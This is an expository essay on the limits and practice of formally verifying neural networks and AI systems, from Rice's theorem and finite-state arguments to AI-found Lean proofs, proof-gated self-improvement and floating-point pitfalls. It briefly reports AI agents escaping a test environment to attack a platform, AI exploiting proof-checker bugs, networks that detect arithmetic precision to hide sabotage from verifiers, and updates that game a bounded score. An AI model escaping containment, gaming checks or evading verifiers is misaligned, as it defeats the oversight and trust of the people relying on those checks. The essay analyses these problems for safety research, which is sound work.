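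If NP = coNP, the conjecture is true, because V could then accept exactly the circuits with property P, and almost no random circuit has that property. Refuting the conjecture would therefore prove that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP.

ARC is interested in explanations like these because it hopes that surprising behaviour in neural networks has them too. The conjecture is only that a suitable V and π exist, and it includes no method for finding either. If we had V, we could use Levin's search to look for π, but the running time would again be unknown. An accepted explanation would also be weaker evidence than a proof tree, because the 1% limit applies to random circuits. A trained network is far from random, and someone might design one specifically so that V accepts a false explanation.

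### A search that nobody could have timed

In 2026, AI systems searched for proofs at a scale that was previously impossible. On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Anthropic's model Claude and published it as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean.

The length of the search was hard to predict. Alpöge's timeline, which Mowshowitz summarises, begins on October 6 with a related result by OpenAI and ends on November 16. Shortly before the announcement, the forecast on Metaculus was still for a proof around 2035, down from the 2040s in July. Claude itself, when asked, put the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05%.

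Earlier failures weren't a useful guide either. In August, Scientific American reported that Claude had tried 650 ideas that didn't work, although it had improved a bound on a related problem. The number theorist James Maynard saw no way to get from those approaches to the hypothesis. Before November, mathematicians couldn't rule out that the hypothesis was true but unprovable from the standard axioms, in which case the search would never have ended.

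Other searches were much shorter. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, one person used ChatGPT and Lean to solve a Paul Erdős problem that had been open for 60 years, in just over 80 minutes of computing time. When a proof is already known, the job is to translate it rather than discover it. Anthropic reports that Claude took 11 days to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles first proved in 1995.

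Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that two checkers each accepted the 61.6-gigabyte exported proof in under half an hour. The checker con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and nanoda took 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80.

Even here, length did not perfectly predict checking time. A Lean proof can contain an instruction to carry out a calculation, so a short passage may take a long time to check. Five of the proof's 175,187 modules exceeded the default step limit of a third checker, lean4lean, but passed after Sutherland raised the limit. A proof tree for a network has no such instructions, so its checking time is easier to predict.

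The checkers needed scrutiny as well. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes how AI models became good at finding bugs in proof checkers that year, including Lean's. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner had not seen one do so without being asked. Breitner therefore wrote con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, assuming set theory is consistent.

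A valid proof is useful only if it proves the right statement. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matches the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. Experts had already vetted that statement.

### How far this carries over to networks

For networks too, an AI system can look for a proof by any method, and we don't have to trust the system if a reliable checker accepts the proof. But while the Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines to state in Lean and never changes, a statement about a network includes all of its weights. If the developer retrains the network, the old proof no longer applies. Someone also has to write the specification, and experts may not agree on what it should contain.

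It is also unclear how much a clever search can shorten the proofs. Mathematicians shorten proofs by finding ideas that cover many cases at once, like the observation about whole numbers in the example with 201 inputs. Training doesn't aim to produce weights that allow such shortcuts. If a network is safe only because thousands of separate regions each happen to have a small positive margin, the shortest proof may have to deal with most of them individually. A better search would then help us find the proof but couldn't make it short. AI systems also can't get around the theorems on undecidable loops, since those apply to every program.

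AI proof search is more promising for the parts of a system outside the network. In Daggitt and colleagues' crosswind example, one part is a proof that any controller meeting the specification keeps the car on the road. This is ordinary mathematics, where AI proof search has been most successful. An AI system could also propose the invariant and the network's specification. We couldn't say how long it would need, but a theorem prover could check the argument about the physics, and a ReLU verifier could check the network with a worst-case time known in advance. If the developer later retrains the network, only the verifier has to run again.

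## Whether the limits of computability matter for finite machines

The undecidability proofs for control loops use counters or digits that can grow without limit, which no real controller has. Researchers disagree about whether this makes undecidability irrelevant to real systems. Most of the debate is in papers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and it starts from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

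### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem concerns what a program computes, not how someone wrote it. A property of programs is semantic if two programs that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. "Never outputs a forbidden command" is semantic, while "has fewer than 100 lines" isn't. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved that **for any non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has it.**

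The proof shows that such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. Suppose a program that runs forever on every input lacks the property. (If it has the property, we can use the opposite property instead.) Let q be a program that has the property. Given any program M and input w, we can write a new program that runs M on w and, if M halts, then behaves like q. If M halts on w, the new program computes the same function as q and has the property. If M doesn't halt, the new program runs forever and lacks the property. An algorithm that decides the property would therefore also decide whether M halts on w.

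The theorem rules out a single algorithm that verifies the safety of all programs, but we may still be able to prove that a particular program is safe. Kang and Kim (2026) make this point in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* about the OpenAI agents that escaped an isolated test environment in July 2026 and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested the environment, but the agents combined several unknown vulnerabilities. A proof can establish that a program has no exploit, which no list of passed tests can do.

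### Machines that halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose to avoid Rice's theorem by building only AI systems that always halt. They assume a judge, a computable function that returns true or false for each input-output pair. They call a system aligned if the judge returns true for every input paired with the system's output.

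One explanation of why alignment is undecidable uses an adversary that runs the verifier on its own code and then does the opposite of the verdict, like the self-referential program in the section on certificates. A step limit prevents this. If every system must stop within T steps and the verifier takes longer than that, the adversary has to stop before the verifier returns a verdict.

An ordinary feed-forward network always halts, because it performs a fixed number of operations on an input of fixed size. If the input has L bits, a verifier can run the network and the judge on all 2ᴸ inputs. This makes alignment decidable, though Melo and colleagues concede that checking every input is intractable. Language models halt too, because the software around them stops after a set number of steps. But an AI agent calls its model in a loop that may never end, so Melo and colleagues suggest a counter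 that eventually forces the whole system into a final state.

Melo and colleagues also write that making halting decidable makes other properties decidable. This is false in general. For any program M, we can build a system that reads a whole number n, runs M for n steps, and outputs "bad" if M has halted by then and "good" otherwise. This system halts on every input, but deciding whether it ever outputs "bad" would require deciding whether M halts. Their conclusion does hold if the inputs have a fixed maximum length. It also holds if the system must stop within a known number of steps T, since it can then read at most T symbols. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), which extends Rice-type limits to gates that approve or reject AI agents, also states that exact evaluation is possible for fixed-length inputs.

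Another of their proposals does not require verifying the network. The system runs the judge on every output and replaces each rejected output with a default that the judge accepts. As long as the network and the judge both halt, the system satisfies the judge by construction. In a control loop, the judge would also have to account for the later consequences of each output, as a control envelope does.

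### What finiteness buys

An image with 784 pixels and 256 brightness levels per pixel can take 256⁷⁸⁴ values, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. This gives an explicit bound on an exhaustive search, but the bound is too large to be useful. Even if each pixel may change by at most one level from a given image, 3⁷⁸⁴ images remain, or about 10³⁷⁴.

Exhaustive search works for small input spaces. A function of one 32-bit number has 4.3 billion possible inputs, which take just over an hour to check at a million evaluations per second. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, used brute force to establish the correct answers to their benchmark problems on activation functions. With 8 bits each, the five ACAS Xu inputs would have about 1.1 trillion combinations, which would take 13 days to check at the same rate. With 32 bits each, they have about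 10⁴⁸.

A deterministic loop with k bits of state has at most 2ᵏ states, so it must repeat one within 2ᵏ steps and then cycle forever. If it hasn't reached a bad state by then, it never will. This applies even to the two-counter network that counts upwards forever in exact arithmetic. In single precision, adding 1 to 2²⁴ gives 2²⁴ again, so the counter stops growing there at the latest. The states repeat within about 34 million runs, which take half a minute at a million runs per second. In double precision, the counter can reach 2⁵³, and the states may take about 570 years to repeat at the same speed. The question is decidable in both cases, but searching until the states repeat is practical only in single precision. The invariant from the section on control loops settles both cases.

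Melo and colleagues accept that real computers are finite and recommend limiting a system to something like 2⁸⁰ states instead of 2^1,000,000. But 2⁸⁰ steps would take 38 million years at a billion per second. They also argue that verifying a finite computer requires a much larger one, which would need a still larger one to verify it. For a deterministic loop with k bits of state, however, time is a bigger obstacle than memory. A verifier can try the starting states one after another and count the steps, which takes about 3k bits of memory but up to 2ᵏ · 2ᵏ steps. The verifier also doesn't need a larger one to verify it if it produces a certificate that a small, trusted program can check.

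### One system or every finite system

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies directly to Melo and colleagues. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that verifying one fixed finite system is decidable, but notes that it can be PSPACE-hard. The paper overstates this result by claiming that, if P ≠ PSPACE, some cases have no sub-exponential procedure. That assumption would rule out only polynomial-time procedures. The 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 illustrate the gap between polynomial and exponential time, since they solve an NP-complete problem in sub-exponential time without showing that P = NP.

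Gumbau Mezquita's main objection is that a guarantee should cover all finite hardware configurations, and that this is undecidable. The argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no program can list exactly the statements of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, such as memory cells, moments in time and the symbol in each cell at each moment. For any Turing machine, we can write a statement that describes a complete run from start to halt. Some finite structure satisfies this statement if and only if the machine halts. A search can therefore find an exception if there is one, but no program can confirm every case in which there is none.

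A developer who releases one network on a known processor doesn't need a guarantee for every size, and can verify the network again before moving it to different hardware. Such guarantees matter for some products, such as a protocol that must coordinate any number of vehicles. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that no algorithm can decide, for every such protocol, whether it works for every number of participants. But the protocol's developer only needs a proof for that one protocol, perhaps by induction on the number of vehicles. Gumbau Mezquita requires more because an AI system might change itself into any configuration.

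### Changes that must come with a proof

Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a computable rule Φ that turns each program into its successor. Under certain conditions on Φ, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the successor has the same safety status. This also follows from Rice's theorem, because "Φ preserves this program's safety status" is a non-trivial semantic property. Gumbau Mezquita further concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a system already known to be safe will still be safe after its next change, and that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

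Neither conclusion follows. In the paper's example, "safe" means that a program halts on every input, and Φ produces a successor that is undefined on every input except 0. The successor is never safe, so if the original program is known to be safe, it is easy to compute whether its successor is safe, because the answer is always "no". Whether an arbitrary program was safe to begin with is undecidable. For other rules, the first conclusion is true. Suppose "safe" means that the program outputs 0 on input 0, and the successor treats each input n as the old program treated n + 1. Knowing that the old program is safe then doesn't help determine whether its successor is safe.

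The second conclusion fails for a network whose developer retrains it every day but passes its output through a fixed filter. The network's behaviour keeps changing, but the filter always keeps the output within a permitted range. Gumbau Mezquita allows for exceptions like this, noting that the theorem may not apply if we restrict the permitted changes, though doing so reduces the capacity for self-improvement.

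A developer can also require a safety proof before accepting any change. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) suggest requiring such proofs for the actions that AI systems recommend, even if nobody understands how those systems work. If a system modifies itself, its first version needs a proof of safety, and each later version needs a proof that it meets the same specification and leaves the proof checker in place. By induction, every version in use is safe, although nobody can predict which changes will pass. This is consistent with Rice's theorem because the checker may reject safe changes.

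Gumbau Mezquita notes that the system has to wait for the checker and loses safe changes whose proofs are too complex. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that some loss is unavoidable. For any gate that always halts and decides whether to accept a proposed update, the paper constructs an update that runs the gate on its own code and improves the system only if the gate rejects it. A gate that never accepts a bad update must therefore reject this good one. Randomizing the gate doesn't help, because a deterministic program could simulate all of its random choices.

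Moser and colleagues recover both guarantees by limiting the number of proposals and the length of each evaluation, but the guarantees then apply only to the score measured within those limits. They construct a series of updates that each raise this score while lowering the true score. Proofs of a fixed specification prevent this kind of drift, although the specification may omit something important.

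Changes to the checker need particular care. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. The machine may rewrite any part of its software, including its proof search, once it has proved the change is beneficial. But Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent proof system containing arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Such a system therefore can't generally prove that a new checker based on an equally strong system is reliable. A fixed checker outside the part that changes avoids this problem.

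Later designs use weaker evidence than proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes on benchmarks instead of proving that they help. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses statistical certificates because formal proofs are hard to obtain for learning systems evaluated with noisy data. For a ReLU network with a precise specification, a developer can still require a proof by running a verifier after each retraining and keeping the old network if the verifier times out.

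### Whether alignment is unsolvable

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) uses the same limits to argue that nobody can guarantee alignment in open-ended use. He cites results showing that verification is undecidable for general programs, EXPSPACE-complete for a type of transformer and NP-complete for ReLU networks. Only the undecidability result rules out a time bound.

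Großmann acknowledges that worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to verify, but considers them appropriate for general guarantees, which must also hold in rare or difficult cases. However, a guarantee about one system must cover unusual inputs to that system, not the unusual systems that are the difficult cases in complexity theory. A proof can cover every input to one network, no matter how hard other networks are to verify.

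Großmann's objection to Guaranteed Safe AI is more convincing. That proposal combines a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. Its guarantee depends on the specification and the model, and an accurate model of an open, changing environment is a strong assumption. Errors in the model would undermine the guarantee even if the verifier finished instantly.

### Quantization and floating-point code

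A program can't read a real number in full and has to work with ever better approximations. Suppose a classifier must return A if x is at least 0 and B otherwise. If x is exactly 0, every approximation is also compatible with a slightly negative number, so the program can never safely answer. In *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning*, Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2025) show that on a connected region such as an interval, no algorithm can exactly compute a classifier that assigns more than one label.

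Quantization replaces the real numbers with a discrete set of values, such as 256 brightness levels. Boche and colleagues prove that every classifier on a bounded set of whole-number inputs is computable, because a program can store a table of all inputs and their labels. As with Sylver coinage, the table may exist without anyone knowing its contents. We could in principle fill in a finished network's table by running the network on every input, but we have no such way to fill in the table of which images really show a cat. Boche and colleagues also prove that if the original function isn't computable, no algorithm can always tell whether the quantized version is close to it.

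In principle, quantization also removes the need for Schanuel's conjecture, since a verifier can try every input to a quantized sigmoid network. But quantization doesn't make verification easier in the worst case. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) proves that verifying quantized ReLU networks with linear specifications is NP-complete, as it is for exact arithmetic. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2020) had already proved PSPACE-hardness, which many readers took as evidence that quantization makes verification harder.

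Alsmann and colleagues attribute the extra difficulty to specifications that can refer to individual bits. Their theorems show that the difficulty also depends on the number of bits per value being part of the input. Since "1,000,000 bits" takes only a few characters to write, a short input can specify very long numbers. If the network is stored at a fixed precision, the problem is NP-complete even with specifications about individual bits.

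Most neural network verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the deployed program rounds its results. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, the activation function x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases as x grows in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994. The computer can't store the denominator 16.00000286 exactly and rounds it up to 16.00000381, which makes the result too small.

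Rounding can also hide deliberate sabotage. In double precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1, but in single precision it equals 0. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use such differences to build networks that detect a computer's precision or the order in which it adds numbers. A network could behave correctly when this sum is 1 and swap its labels when it is 0. A valid proof about the network in exact arithmetic would then not apply to the deployed network. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already shown how to efficiently find inputs that expose false proofs by two verifiers.

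A proof over the real numbers still covers the code if we can bound the rounding error. If the program's output always lies within η of the exact output, we can prove that it is positive by proving that the exact output stays above η. When a computer adds n numbers in any order, in single precision and rounding to the nearest value, the error is at most about (n − 1) · 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. For 784 numbers, that is about 0.005% of the sum of absolute values, which a network with a wide margin may tolerate even after later layers amplify it. For 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, the bound is about 4, so a verifier that allowed for this error couldn't rely on the sum being 1.

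Another option is to verify the code directly. Manino and colleagues ran eight software verifiers on 912 problems about neural-network code, all of them decidable. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% of the problems and an incorrect one on 3%.

### Using a guarantee without a time bound

A guarantee without a time bound can still show that a search isn't futile. For example, such a guarantee gives a developer good reason to prefer interval arithmetic with repeated halving to a single pass, even if they don't know how long the halving will take.

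Such guarantees also suit searches with no deadline. Once a control loop is in service, a spare computer can keep searching for violations. Any violation it finds is real, and the developer may be able to correct the fault before it causes an accident. A developer can also use a simple, verified controller while a program searches for a safety proof for a better one, and switch if it finds one.

The theory behind these guarantees can also help designers by showing what prevents a time bound. A designer can then remove the obstacle, for instance by adding a step counter or stating a tolerance. Melo and colleagues, like Tegmark and Omohundro, recommend building systems that suit verification from the start.

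The case against relying on an unbounded guarantee is strongest when a release decision has a date. Suppose a developer thinks a property has an even chance of being true and searches for a proof for a year without success. Let s be the probability that the search would have finished by then if the property were true. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is true is now

(1 − s)/(2 − s).

If s is 0.9, this is 9%. If s is 0.01, it is 49.7%, so a year without a result has changed almost nothing. An unbounded guarantee implies only that s approaches 1 as the search continues. After one year, s could have any value, so the developer doesn't know what to conclude.

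Kang and Kim prove a related result about searches in which an AI model generates candidates and a checker tests them. If the question is undecidable, any such search that returns "no" after a computable number of attempts is wrong on infinitely many instances, however good the model is.

The developer can estimate s from past runs on similar systems, as the timeout predictor for ReLU verifiers does. A worst-case bound of 10⁹⁰ subproblems doesn't help, because it doesn't indicate how likely the verifier is to finish within a year. A decidable question can therefore leave the developer in the same position as an undecidable one. The developer could refuse to release the system without a proof, which prevents an unsafe release but may delay a safe one forever. It would then make sense to set a date in advance for stopping the search and either simplifying the system or weakening the specification.
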